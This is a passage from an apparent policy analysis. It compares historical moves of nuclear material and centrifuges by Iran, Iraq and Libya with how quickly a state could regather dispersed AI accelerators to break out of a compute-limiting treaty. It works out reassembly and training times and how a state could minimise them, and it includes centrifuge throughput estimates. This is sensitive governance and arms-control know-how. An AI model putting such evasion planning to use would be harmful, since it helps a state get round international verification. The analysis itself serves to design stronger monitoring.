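The American government has been more definite, maintaining in July 2026 that more than 900 pounds (408 kilograms) of HEU remained beneath the rubble of the bombed sites, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026). If that is right, most of the stock has hardly moved, and blocked tunnels rather than its weight keep it in place, so a state that wanted it back would have to dig it out before transporting it.

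Diplomats hadn't settled the matter by late 2026. In June, American officials announced that Iran had agreed to dilute the uranium under a peace deal and that the two countries would discuss how to handle it, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). By July, the United States was demanding that Iran hand it over. On 11 November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

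Two days later, the IAEA told its members that it still had no access to the bombed sites and no account of the HEU. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency was also worried about an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attacks. Diplomats believe this plant is in the Isfahan tunnels too. If so, Iran might have uranium and an enrichment plant in the same place, but the IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or condition.

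At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran now makes the return of inspectors depend on a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

### What a moved kilogram is worth on arrival

Enriched uranium needs no power or network when it arrives, and engineers don't have to test thousands of pieces together before using any of it. A damaged container may leak and poison people, but the uranium left inside is as usable as before.

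Uranium also remains usable after long storage. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the material in Kazakhstan was still fit for weapons years after the navy project had ended. AI chips stored for that long would be far behind the current generation. If Iran's stock has survived in sealed containers, it is as usable as it was in June 2025.

Once 42 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium reach a plant, technicians can start making the parts for one weapon while the rest of the material is still in transit. A computing cluster can also start work before it is complete, but with a tenth of its chips, the same training run would take about ten times as long.

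Carrying so much fissile material in one truck is also risky for the state that moves it, because a single airstrike, crash or raid could destroy or capture several bombs' worth. If a state filled 47 trucks with its GB300 racks, losing one truck would reduce its computing capacity by only about 2 percent.

After the uranium arrives safely, technicians still have to turn the hexafluoride into metal and shape it for a weapon, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks. If the designers want 90 percent uranium, it has to be enriched further first. Iran may need much longer than three weeks, because the estimate assumes working plants and the IAEA lists Iran's main uranium conversion plant among the sites damaged in June 2025.

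## Moving enrichment equipment: Iraq in 1991, Libya in 2004 and Iran's centrifuge cascades

Like AI chips, enrichment equipment has to be reinstalled after a move, and outsiders have timed or photographed several moves. Iraq drove its machines around the desert in 1991 to hide them from inspectors. Libya gave up its equipment in 2004, and the United States shipped it out within about six weeks. Iran removed 13,000 centrifuges over three months spanning 2015 and 2016, and inspectors recorded how fast it installed new ones in 2024.

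### Why a cascade is hard to move

A gas centrifuge is mostly a thin-walled tube, the rotor, which a motor spins inside a sealed casing. The rotor wall moves faster than sound, so a slight imbalance makes it shake and a larger one tears it apart. Nuclear Engineering International describes a suspension system that holds the rotor upright. In many designs, a magnet steadies the top without touching it, and the bottom turns on a fine pin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* lists these magnets and the rotor material among the things a country may be unable to make itself. A bump that a server would survive can damage the bearing or upset the balance, so a careful crew secures the rotors before a journey and checks them afterwards.

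A centrifuge's casing has to hold a near-vacuum, because air would slow and heat the rotor, and the pipes have to be just as airtight. Each machine has three pipes: one brings in uranium hexafluoride gas, one removes the slightly enriched gas, and one removes the depleted gas. Iran's recent cascades have 174 machines, so each cascade has 522 connections. A leak at any connection lets in moist air, which reacts with the gas and leaves solid deposits.

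Centrifuges that have run contain leftover uranium. In Nasralla and Murphy's *Iran starts dismantling nuclear equipment, UN report says*, a senior diplomat calls dismantling them "a much more complicated thing than the clean ones". Workers have to pump out the gas and seal the openings before moving them. An accelerator rack can leak coolant, but the coolant doesn't poison people breathing nearby.

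To start a cascade, operators first pump out the air, check for leaks and bring the rotors up to speed. They then passivate the machines by running gas through them and remixing the enriched and depleted streams at the end, so the cascade produces no enriched uranium. After that, they begin collecting enriched uranium, which requires a feed and withdrawal station. The station heats solid uranium hexafluoride into gas at one end and freezes the products into cylinders at the other.

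### How many machines for one bomb a year

A single IR-1 or IR-6 centrifuge would fit on a hand trolley. The IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common model, is about two metres tall and has a rotor roughly 10 centimetres across. The newer IR-6 has a wider, carbon-fibre rotor, though Iran has published less about its dimensions.

Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both how much uranium it processes and how far it separates the isotopes. One bomb's worth of uranium, called a significant quantity, contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which amounts to 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. If a plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, each kilogram of that product takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 SWU. A significant quantity therefore takes about 5,400 SWU (27.8 × 193).

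Analysts usually estimate that an IR-1 centrifuge produces 0.8 to 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, so making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year takes 6,000 to 6,750 of them.

The output of the IR-6 can be worked out from an estimate by David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. Albright (2024), in *Iran's Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, calculated that eight more IR-6 cascades would bring the plant to about 3.6 times its previous capacity. Fordow, an underground site near the city of Qom, then had 1,044 IR-1s and about 348 IR-6s, and the expansion would add 1,392 IR-6s. If an IR-6 does the work of *r* IR-1s, then

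1,044 + 1,740*r* = 3.6 × (1,044 + 348*r*)

and *r* is about 5.6. An IR-6 therefore produces 4.5 to 5 SWU a year, and 1,100 to 1,200 of them, or six or seven cascades, can make a bomb's worth in a year. Breakdowns would raise that number somewhat.

A state that already has partly enriched uranium needs far fewer machines or far less time to make weapons-grade uranium. Albright estimated that ten IR-6 cascades could turn the 60 percent enriched uranium Iran had in May 2024 into 92 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about ten days. In the summer of 2024, two IR-6 cascades at Fordow were making almost 6 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a month from 5 percent uranium. In December, without moving any centrifuges, Iran began feeding these cascades 20 percent uranium instead, which raised their output to more than 34 kilograms a month.

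### Iran takes out 13,000 centrifuges

Iran had 19,138 centrifuges installed on 18 October 2015, when it began dismantling them under the nuclear deal, according to Iran Times. It could keep 6,104, so it had to remove 13,034. By 15 November it had removed 4,530, an average of 162 a day. These were the easier ones to remove because, as Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* notes, none had been enriching uranium.

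Iran had finished the job by 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that it had met its commitments and the other parties lifted sanctions. The whole job took 90 days, an average of at least 145 machines a day. After mid-November the average was still at least 137 a day, even though the crews had moved on to machines that had held uranium. The diplomat who warned of the extra work was surely right, but Iran evidently found enough people to do it. The government had a strong reason to hurry, because it wanted the sanctions lifted before an election in February.

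The crews also removed much of the equipment connecting the machines. IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) lists pipework, a withdrawal station's equipment and the links between cascades at Fordow. At the pilot plant in Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, workers disabled one cascade by removing the rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Most of the removed equipment went into a hall at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring. The last surplus machines from Fordow reached that hall in January 2017, just inside the one-year deadline, as Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*.

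Iran stored the centrifuges in the same building as the plant they came from, so it would barely have had to move them if it decided to reinstall them. The pipework was the bigger obstacle. An agreement on AI chips could create a similar obstacle by requiring owners to take apart the network in any hall they emptied.

The IAEA's report doesn't estimate how long Iran would need to put everything back. The nearest official figure from the time is the breakout time of about a year, but that covers the whole deal, including enrichment time. Iran's later installation work is a better basis for an estimate.

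### How fast Iran installs centrifuges

Iran began dropping its commitments in May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. In February 2021 it stopped letting inspectors check that the stored centrifuges were still in storage, and in June 2022 it had the monitoring equipment removed. Since then the IAEA has been unable to keep track of Iran's centrifuges, though it could still count those installed at Natanz and Fordow. Its quarterly reports contain enough dates to calculate how quickly Iran installed them.

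In June 2024 the IAEA's board censured Iran. On 9 and 10 June Iran gave notice that it would install eight cascades of 174 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow within three to four weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report* (2024). Two cascades were complete by 11 June, so the crews had probably started before the notice. They had time to prepare, because the Arms Control Association's *Reacting to Censure, Iran Expands Enrichment Activities* traces the plan back to November 2022 and mentions preparations in between.

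On 23 June inspectors counted four finished cascades, which put Iran on schedule, but work on the other four hadn't begun. All eight were in place by the next count, on 26 August, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024).

Natanz was expanding at the same time. In mid-July, crews there had just started installing the first of 18 cascades of IR-2m centrifuges, another newer model. They had finished ten by 24 August and, according to the IAEA's November 2024 report, 16 by 29 October. The table assumes 174 machines in each cascade.

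| Work | Machines | Days | Machines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, first four weeks (2015) | 4,530 | 28 | 162 |
| Removal, complete (2015–16) | 13,034 | at most 90 | at least 145 |
| Fordow, first four IR-6 cascades (2024) | 696 | 14 or more | at most 50 |
| Fordow, all eight cascades (2024) | 1,392 | at most 78 | about 18 or more |
| Natanz, first ten IR-2m cascades (2024) | 1,740 | 41 | 42 |
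| Natanz, next six IR-2m cascades (2024) | 1,044 | 66 | 16 |

The longer-term average is lower. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024, 2025) counted nearly 7,400 centrifuges of the newer types in May 2024 and about 13,355 in February 2025. The total across both sites therefore grew by about 22 a day over those nine months.

Iran removed centrifuges three or four times as fast as it installed them in its best weeks. Racks also left Sacramento faster than they were installed in Memphis, by a similar factor.

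At 42 to 50 machines a day, Iran would have needed nine or ten months to reinstall all 13,034 centrifuges, plus any time needed for the pipework. But it could have started with the IR-2ms, which were several times as productive as the IR-1. There were about 1,000 of them in storage, and Iran could have reinstalled them in three or four weeks if their pipes were ready.

Installing the connecting pipes can take longer than installing the centrifuges. At Natanz, inspectors first saw workers installing these pipes for another group of cascades in April 2024, and the work was finished by late October. Seven months later, 11 of the 18 cascades planned for the space were complete. Iran does not seem to have been rushing, so this timeline is weak evidence of the fastest possible pace, but it does show how much installation depends on a prepared hall.

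### Installed but not enriching

All eight of the new Fordow cascades stood idle for months. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran fed uranium into the first two on 5 December 2024. That was more than five months after it had finished the first four and at least 14 weeks after it had installed all eight. By 28 May 2025 five were enriching. Iran hadn't begun passivating the other three, according to the IAEA's May 2025 report. Sixteen days later Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA (2025) lists Fordow and both Natanz plants among the sites affected.

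The same was true on a larger scale at Natanz. This table covers the three main groups of newer centrifuges. The figures from August 2024 on come from the IAEA's reports, and the May 2024 figures are calculated from the changes those reports give.

| Cascades installed / enriching | May 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, IR-6 | 2 / 2 | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
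| Natanz, IR-2m | 21 / 9 | 31 / 15 | 37 / 15 | 39 / 31 |
| Natanz, IR-4 | 12 / 3 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 23 / 12 |
| Total | 35 / 14 | 53 / 29 | 59 / 29 | 72 / 50 |

Iran was using its centrifuges to bargain, so these gaps don't measure how long a cascade takes to start up. A government can leave an installed cascade idle as a threat, then start feeding it uranium later, timing this as a response to a censure. Technical trouble may also have contributed to the delays, but the IAEA's figures don't distinguish technical delays from deliberate ones.

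Two other cases better show how quickly Iran could start machines when it wanted to. On 13 June 2024 it announced in a letter a new IR-6 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant. Inspectors found all 174 machines in place on 22 June and saw the cascade being fed on 23 July, 40 days after the announcement. In the same letter Iran said it would start 15 cascades already installed in the main plant. All 15, about 2,600 machines, were enriching by 14 July. So start-up takes a month at most, even for a large group, and perhaps much less, since inspectors didn't visit every day.

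Fordow also shows that a plant can run before it is finished. Iran had earlier dismantled the feed and withdrawal station meant for the new cascades, and had not reinstalled it by May 2025. Operators instead collected the new cascades' product in a cylinder that another group of cascades used for its depleted uranium. xAI similarly used rented turbines while it waited for grid power.

Inspectors who monitor dispersed chips would face the same problem of interpretation. A hall full of racks that nobody has switched on could be a few days or a month from a training run, and they couldn't tell which by counting the racks.

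### The Libyan airlift

Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes. Experts spent about two weeks there preparing the first shipment, according to VOA. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) reports that a C-17, a large American military transport aircraft, landed near Tripoli at about 9.30 p.m. on 25 January 2004 with its markings painted over. Americans, Britons and Libyans loaded 17 pallets in almost five hours, using hand signals where they had no common language, and the aircraft was taxiing by 2.15 a.m.

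It carried 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents and uranium hexafluoride. The Federal Register (2004) dates the removal to 27 January and says the four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride needed a national security exemption because they weren't certified for transport.

A C-17 has room for 18 pallets and can lift about 77 tonnes. The cargo nearly filled the floor at a third of that weight, whereas accelerator racks would reach the weight limit before they filled the floor.

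The airlift took only the most sensitive items, less than 5 percent of the total by weight, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2004). The rest left by sea in March. Tobey puts that shipment at 1,000 tons, including more centrifuge parts, 38 tons of special steel, missiles with their launchers, and a prefabricated plant for making uranium hexafluoride. A White House spokesman put it at 500 tons, according to Arab News (2004). The Energy Department's percentage implies a total of more than 550 tons, which fits Tobey's figure better than the spokesman's.

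Donald Mahley, who led the American team, had eight days to load the ship. Libyan drivers brought only 10 of the 55 trailer loads in the first three days. After he complained to the head of Libyan intelligence, the authorities closed the roads between the depots and the docks to other traffic at night, and the remaining 45 loads arrived on time. Libya's logistics were not especially efficient, but it still moved all 55 loads across one city in about a week. Fifty-five trucks could carry 660 GB300 racks, equivalent to almost 119,000 H100s.

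Libya's cargo was easier to pack than a working plant. Libya had bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but assembled only a few small test cascades, so most of the equipment had never run and contained no uranium. When officials showed some of it to journalists in Tennessee in March 2004, about a dozen two-metre centrifuge casings stood among wooden crates, according to Mail & Guardian's *Libya's nuclear secrets unveiled in Tennessee* (2004). The equipment was going into storage and didn't have to be reinstalled, so the airlift is evidence only about packing and transport.

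### The Iraqi convoy

Iraq's main enrichment programme used calutrons rather than centrifuges. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. David Kay, the chief inspector who found the machines, thought Iraq had chosen the method partly because nobody would look for it.

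A calutron needs an enormous magnet. The magnet discs that Iraq was hiding were 12 feet (3.7 metres) across and weighed 40 tons each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992). Each disc weighed as much as two dozen GB300 racks.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear equipment and accept inspections. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked, stripped buildings. As the team left, satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs just outside the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay attributes the discovery to luck, because the photo analyst had earlier studied a bombed site elsewhere and remembered the same odd shapes.

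Kay's team went to find the discs in late June. The photographs were secret, so the team wasn't allowed to show them to the Iraqis, and at first it told them a day ahead where it wanted to go. Its escorts took it to the wrong place, which the inspectors discovered using a satellite positioning device. Guards then kept them out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. American analysts lost track of the equipment and found it again several times.

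On 28 June the team went unannounced to a different camp, near Falluja. The guards refused to open the gate, but the commander let a few inspectors climb a water tower. Within two minutes they saw dust at the back of the camp, where a long line of tank transporters was leaving by an emergency exit that the satellite analysts had missed. The drivers hadn't had time to raise their loading ramps, which were stirring up the dust. Other inspectors drove round through village markets and onto a motorway to catch up with the transporters.

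Kay counted more than 85 vehicles, while *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) gives nearly a hundred. Much of the cargo was uncovered, and several vehicles had stalled. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the inspectors' cameras, according to *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad*, but the inspectors kept their photographs.

The Security Council decided the same day to send a high-level mission to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's non-compliance with its safeguards obligations* (1991), the agency's board formally found Iraq in breach on 18 July, and on 15 August the Security Council ordered it to halt nearly all nuclear work. Inspectors found most of the equipment buried around the desert. Iraqi troops had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick. Destruction of the equipment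 began in the autumn.

Iraq confessed less than ten days after the photographs. But it had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and a great power that broke an AI agreement wouldn't give in so easily.

The convoy had about twice as many trucks as the 47 that could carry 100,000 H100-equivalents in GB300 racks, and its cargo was far more distinctive. But inspectors caught it only because they were at the right gate and had permission to climb a tower. Satellite images had shown roughly where to look but had not shown the exit. This is a reason to have people or cameras at each site when chips are dispersed, since forty-odd ordinary trucks leaving from dozens of places would be much harder to spot from above.

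Heavy electrical equipment also revealed Iraq's enrichment work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the first team noticed a huge power supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that such a factory wouldn't need. Iraq had removed the calutrons but left the wiring. A data hall would be just as conspicuous after its racks were removed or while it was being prepared to receive them.

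### A cascade and a cluster compared

Centrifuge cascades and AI clusters can both lose a few machines and keep working. A full pair of IR-6 cascades at Fordow has about 350 centrifuges, but in August 2024 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent there with 332, about 5 percent fewer. Operators can isolate a failed centrifuge and keep gas flowing through the others, much as engineers leave a broken server out of a training run. A rotor that breaks at full speed is scrap, whereas technicians can often fix a server by replacing a part. When the 2015 deal took effect, Iran had more than 500 spare IR-1s for the 6,104 it was allowed to keep installed, or about 8 percent. Lenovo advises owners of accelerator racks to keep 2 percent spares.

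Leaks do more harm in a centrifuge cascade than in an AI cluster. Air that gets in at one joint can spread through the shared pipes and spoil the vacuum for many machines, while a coolant leak usually stops one rack. A cluster is more sensitive to a slow part, such as one bad network link.

The availability of skilled workers limits how quickly both centrifuges and AI clusters can be installed, but centrifuge specialists are much scarcer. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, and Iran had been training its own specialists for decades before it installed 50 machines a day. Any country with a large cloud-computing industry already has people who commission clusters. They also have less to assemble, because newer racks come wired from the factory, whereas crews have to connect centrifuges to their pipes on site.

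A very small part of a cascade has little military value. At Natanz, Iran has fed uranium into groups of 20 or fewer centrifuges, which enrich it to no more than 2 percent, and it tests single machines without collecting any enriched uranium. By contrast, one server with eight accelerators can run a capable AI model or train a small one. With both technologies, the time needed to produce the prohibited result rises roughly in proportion as the amount of equipment falls. If seven IR-6 cascades make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium in a year, one cascade needs seven years.

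Cascades don't have to be in the same place, however. In the summer of 2024, Fordow used almost a tonne of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 5 percent and produced none, so the supply must have come from another site, presumably Natanz. The two plants needed no link other than a truck carrying a few cylinders. Iran could have spread seven cascades over seven hidden buildings and lost little besides convenience. AI chips in seven buildings are still much less useful for a training run than the same chips in one. Dispersal should therefore hinder a state with AI chips more than a state with centrifuges.

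## How long it would take to gather dispersed chips at one site

A state that openly left an agreement and already had a powered, networked hall would need roughly 12 to 16 weeks to gather 100,000 accelerators there, assuming its crews worked at or slightly below the pace xAI reached in Memphis. With several strong crews working in parallel, it might need five weeks. In either case, each truck would spend less than a week on the road.

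### The formula

A simple sum gives the reassembly time:

*T* = *R* + *D* + *N*/*r* + *C*

*R* is the time the slowest site takes to unplug and pack its racks, and *D* is the time the longest journey takes. *N* is the number of racks, and *r* is the number crews can install per day. *C* is the time needed to finish testing after the last rack is installed.

Crews at different sites can work at the same time, so the total removal time is the time needed at the slowest site. Splitting the same racks among more sites can shorten removal, because each site has fewer racks and crews don't have to queue for one lift and loading dock. Suppose a crew can drain, unplug and crate four racks a day. Ten crews, the most that fit in one building, would need 35 days to remove 1,389 racks from it. If the same racks were spread over 116 sites with up to 12 racks each, removal would take three days, provided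 the state could find 116 crews.

Trucks can also travel at the same time, so 116 trucks that each drive 2,000 kilometres would arrive about as soon as a single truck. Their combined distance of 232,000 kilometres would affect the total time only if trucks had to go back for another load.

Installing twice as many racks takes twice as long, because they are all at one site and the same crews install them in turn.

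The formula overstates the total time when the sites are at different distances, because crews can start installing racks from the nearer sites before the rest arrive. If the nearest trucks arrive five days before the farthest, crews that install 20 racks a day can install 100 in between. The longer journey adds nothing to the total if the nearer sites supply at least 100 racks. The estimates below assume all sites are equally far away, so they slightly overstate the effect of distance.

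### 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators fills 1,389 racks at 72 chips per rack. If these are GB200 racks, they weigh about 1,900 tonnes and have the computing capacity of 250,000 H100s. At 12 crated racks per truck, they make 116 truckloads, or 100 to 140 depending on the rack model and packing. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to ずんこ。's *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (2026), so a cluster of this size is a realistic target for a state that wants a frontier model.

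Removal takes three days, as in the example of 116 sites. The rate of four racks per crew per day is slower than in the Sacramento move, but the movers there had no coolant to drain and didn't use crates. The week for final testing is a guess. Engineers can test most racks while crews are still installing others, so only the tests of the whole cluster are left for the end.

One driver doing ten hours a day at 70 kilometres an hour covers 700 kilometres a day, so a journey of 500 kilometres takes one day, 2,000 kilometres takes three and 4,000 takes six. Two drivers taking turns around the clock could cover 4,000 kilometres in about two and a half days.

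An aircraft flies the same distance in about five hours, but crews also have to truck the racks to the airport, strap them to pallets and load them, then reverse these steps after landing. A reasonable estimate for the whole trip is two days, so flying saves up to four days over a truck with one driver and almost no time over a truck with two. The whole load would need 19 flights by Boeing 747 freighter, so a state with only one or two aircraft would do better with trucks.

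Installation takes about 70 days at 20 racks a day, 20 days at 70 racks a day, and 10 days at 140 racks a day. Only the lowest rate has much evidence behind it. xAI installed slightly more, 24 to 26 racks a day, in its best phases with new machines. At the middle estimate for used hardware, 1,000 accelerators (14 racks) a day, installation would take 99 days.

Installing 70 racks a day, or about 5,000 accelerators, would be faster than anyone has credibly shown at a single site. In 2026 Oracle delivered about 3,100 accelerators (43 racks) a day across all its sites. A government that could order the staff of several cloud companies to one place might reach 70 racks a day, for instance by having five crews each install 14 a day in separate halls. The highest rate, 140 racks a day, is better treated as an upper limit than a forecast. Crews would have to plug in about 10,000 network cables a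 day, more than five times the Memphis pace for the same kind of link, and a mistake in the procedure could spread to hundreds of racks before anyone noticed.

Adding three days for removal and a week for final testing gives these totals, in days:

| Racks installed per day | Installation alone | Total, 500 km by road | Total, 2,000 km by road | Total, 4,000 km by road | Total, 4,000 km by air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
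| 14 | 99 | 110 | 112 | 115 | 111 |
| 20 | 69 | 80 | 82 | 85 | 81 |
| 70 | 20 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 32 |
| 140 | 10 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 22 |

Moving the chips 4,000 kilometres instead of 500 adds five days in every row, while handling 70 racks a day instead of 14 saves 79 days. A government in a hurry would therefore focus on finding technicians, since distance would make little difference.

The trucks would mostly deliver racks faster than the crews could handle them. If all 116 trucks arrived within a day or two, the crates would cover about 2,500 square metres, or a third of a football pitch. At 20 racks a day, the crews would take more than two months to reach the last crates.

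### A thousand H100s

A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues needs far less hardware. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which weigh about 16 tonnes without packaging and fit in two trucks when boxed.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the 200,000 chips at Colossus. That is 10¹⁵ per chip, about the peak of an H100. Training runs don't reach this peak. At 40 percent of it, slightly more cautious than the half assumed at the start, a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

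The treaty draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two eight-chip servers would need almost five years for the same training run, so a state would have a good reason to collect 63 pairs of them. Each pair fits in a van, and one small crew can unplug and pack it in a day. If a team at the receiving site installs 25 servers a day and then tests them for three days, reassembly takes 10 days when the servers start 500 kilometres away and 15 days when they start 4,000 kilometres away. The training run takes another 29 days, so the state would have its prohibited model after 39 to 44 days.

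Driving 4,000 kilometres takes six days for either cluster. That is 40 percent of the reassembly time for this smaller cluster, because there is less to install, but only 7 percent for the large one at 20 racks a day.

A single newer rack, the GB200, counts as 180 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 160 days. Twelve would need 13 days. Each of the 116 sites in the large example could therefore exceed the limit within two weeks without moving any chips, and only on-site supervision would prevent it. Dispersing racks in groups of 12 still slows much larger runs, such as those used to train today's best models.

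### Adding the training run

At the same 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would need 145 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was roughly the size of the run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI used to list as the largest known. By late October 2026 the largest estimate was almost 10²⁷ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), which takes the figure from a New York Times chart of Epoch AI's data. The same chips would need 289 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

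The departing state in the large example has GB200s, which are 2.5 times as fast. The last two columns give the training time plus the reassembly time for sites 2,000 kilometres away.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Training on 100,000 H100s (days) | Training on 100,000 GB200s (days) | Breakout time at 20 racks a day (days) | Breakout time at 70 racks a day (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29 | 12 | 94 | 45 |
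| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 | 58 | 140 | 91 |
| 10²⁷ | 289 | 116 | 198 | 149 |

The training times in the table may be overestimates, because developers are moving to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed. In a calculation from *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong discussion, 200,000 H100s running in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. If a state could train its whole model in 8-bit arithmetic, the training times would halve, but reassembly would take just as long.

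A state might also settle for a smaller training run. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. They included some that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers both the initial training on text and later training by trial and reward, and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

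Vladimir Nesov replies in the same thread that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having taken more compute. But he also guesses that training methods new in 2026 are about three times as efficient per operation, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would now take 10²⁶. Either way, the smallest run in the table is the first to worry about. Its training takes only 12 days after 82 days of reassembly.

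### Gathering fewer chips

With a run that short, it would be a mistake for the state to wait for all its chips. Each extra rack shortens the training but delays its start. If crews install *a* accelerators a day and the run needs *W* accelerator-days of work, gathering *n* accelerators and then training takes

*n*/*a* + *W*/*n*

days, apart from removal, driving and final tests. This is shortest when the two terms are equal, at *n* = √(*aW*).

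A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.16 million GB200-days, and crews could install 20 racks, or 1,440 accelerators, a day. The state would therefore finish soonest by gathering about 41,000 accelerators. Installation and the run would each take about 28 days, and removal, a 2,000-kilometre drive and final tests would add 13. The state would have its model after about 70 days, compared with 94 if it gathered all its accelerators first. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ideal number is 129,000, which is more than the state has, so it would gather everything.

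It could finish even sooner by starting the run on the first racks and adding others along the way. Operators can restart a run from its last saved copy on a larger cluster. If restarting took no time, the number of working accelerators would rise steadily and the run would finish 40 days after the first racks were ready, or 53 days after the decision to leave. In practice, each enlargement takes some time and testing, so 53 days is the minimum at this rate of installation.

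The best models the agreement permits could shorten breakout further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if a country already has AI that can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. The arithmetic here leaves out that effect because it assumes a known amount of training. Other states would also have less than the full breakout time to act, because their response needs time to take effect, as in Gan's model.

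### How much of the delay comes from distance?

Moving dispersed chips involves unplugging them, driving them somewhere and installing them again, and only the drive depends on distance. Changing where the same 1,389 racks start from separates the three. These are the reassembly times in days:

| Where the racks are when the state leaves | 20 racks a day | 70 racks a day | 140 racks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
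| Running in the one hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In crates next door | 76 | 27 | 17 |
| Running at small sites next door | 79 | 30 | 20 |
| Running at small sites 2,000 km away | 82 | 33 | 23 |
| Running at small sites 4,000 km away | 85 | 36 | 26 |

At 20 racks a day and a distance of 2,000 kilometres, installation and testing account for 76 of the 82 days of delay, unplugging and packing for three, and the drive for three. Even at 140 racks a day, with every stage except the drive as fast as it could plausibly be, a 2,000-kilometre drive makes up only 13 percent of the total, and a 4,000-kilometre drive 23 percent.

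The zeros in the top row are slightly too low, because engineers would need some days to take the chips off their permitted work and set up the training run. A hall that had only served users might also lack a fast enough network between its racks, in which case it would not count as a ready site.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists dismantling data centres as one possible way to lengthen breakout times. By these figures, a state whose racks are in crates across the road would need nearly as long to start a training run as one whose racks are running on the other side of the country. Unlike crated racks, dispersed racks can keep running permitted models in the meantime.

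### Too few trucks

Trucking limits how fast the chips can be gathered only if there are very few trucks. The number of trucks needed to keep the installers busy is the number of racks they install in a day, times the length of a round trip in days, divided by the 12 racks each truck carries. Installing 20 racks a day from 2,000 kilometres away, with a six-day round trip, would take ten trucks.

If the state had only those ten trucks, distance would matter a great deal. From 500 kilometres away, they could deliver 60 racks a day, three times what the crews could install. From 4,000 kilometres, they could deliver only 10 a day, and gathering everything would take 155 days instead of 85 unless the state hired ten more trucks in time.

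Any country with 100,000 accelerators has thousands of heavy trucks, though fewer of them have the air suspension that careful shippers prefer. Libya found enough vehicles to move 55 trailer loads in about a week.

### Too few technicians

A shortage of technicians delays the work more, because installation takes up most of the time. If crews have half the technicians and install 10 racks a day instead of 20, installation takes 139 days and the total time at 2,000 kilometres rises from 82 days to 152.

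The state could use fewer people for removal. A crew that spends three days at each site and one day travelling to the next clears an average of three racks a day, so seven crews could keep installers supplied at 20 racks a day. At that rate, the other 109 crews in the example would not make the move any faster. The state would do better to send their skilled members to the receiving site and leave most of the packing to movers.

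### Damaged racks

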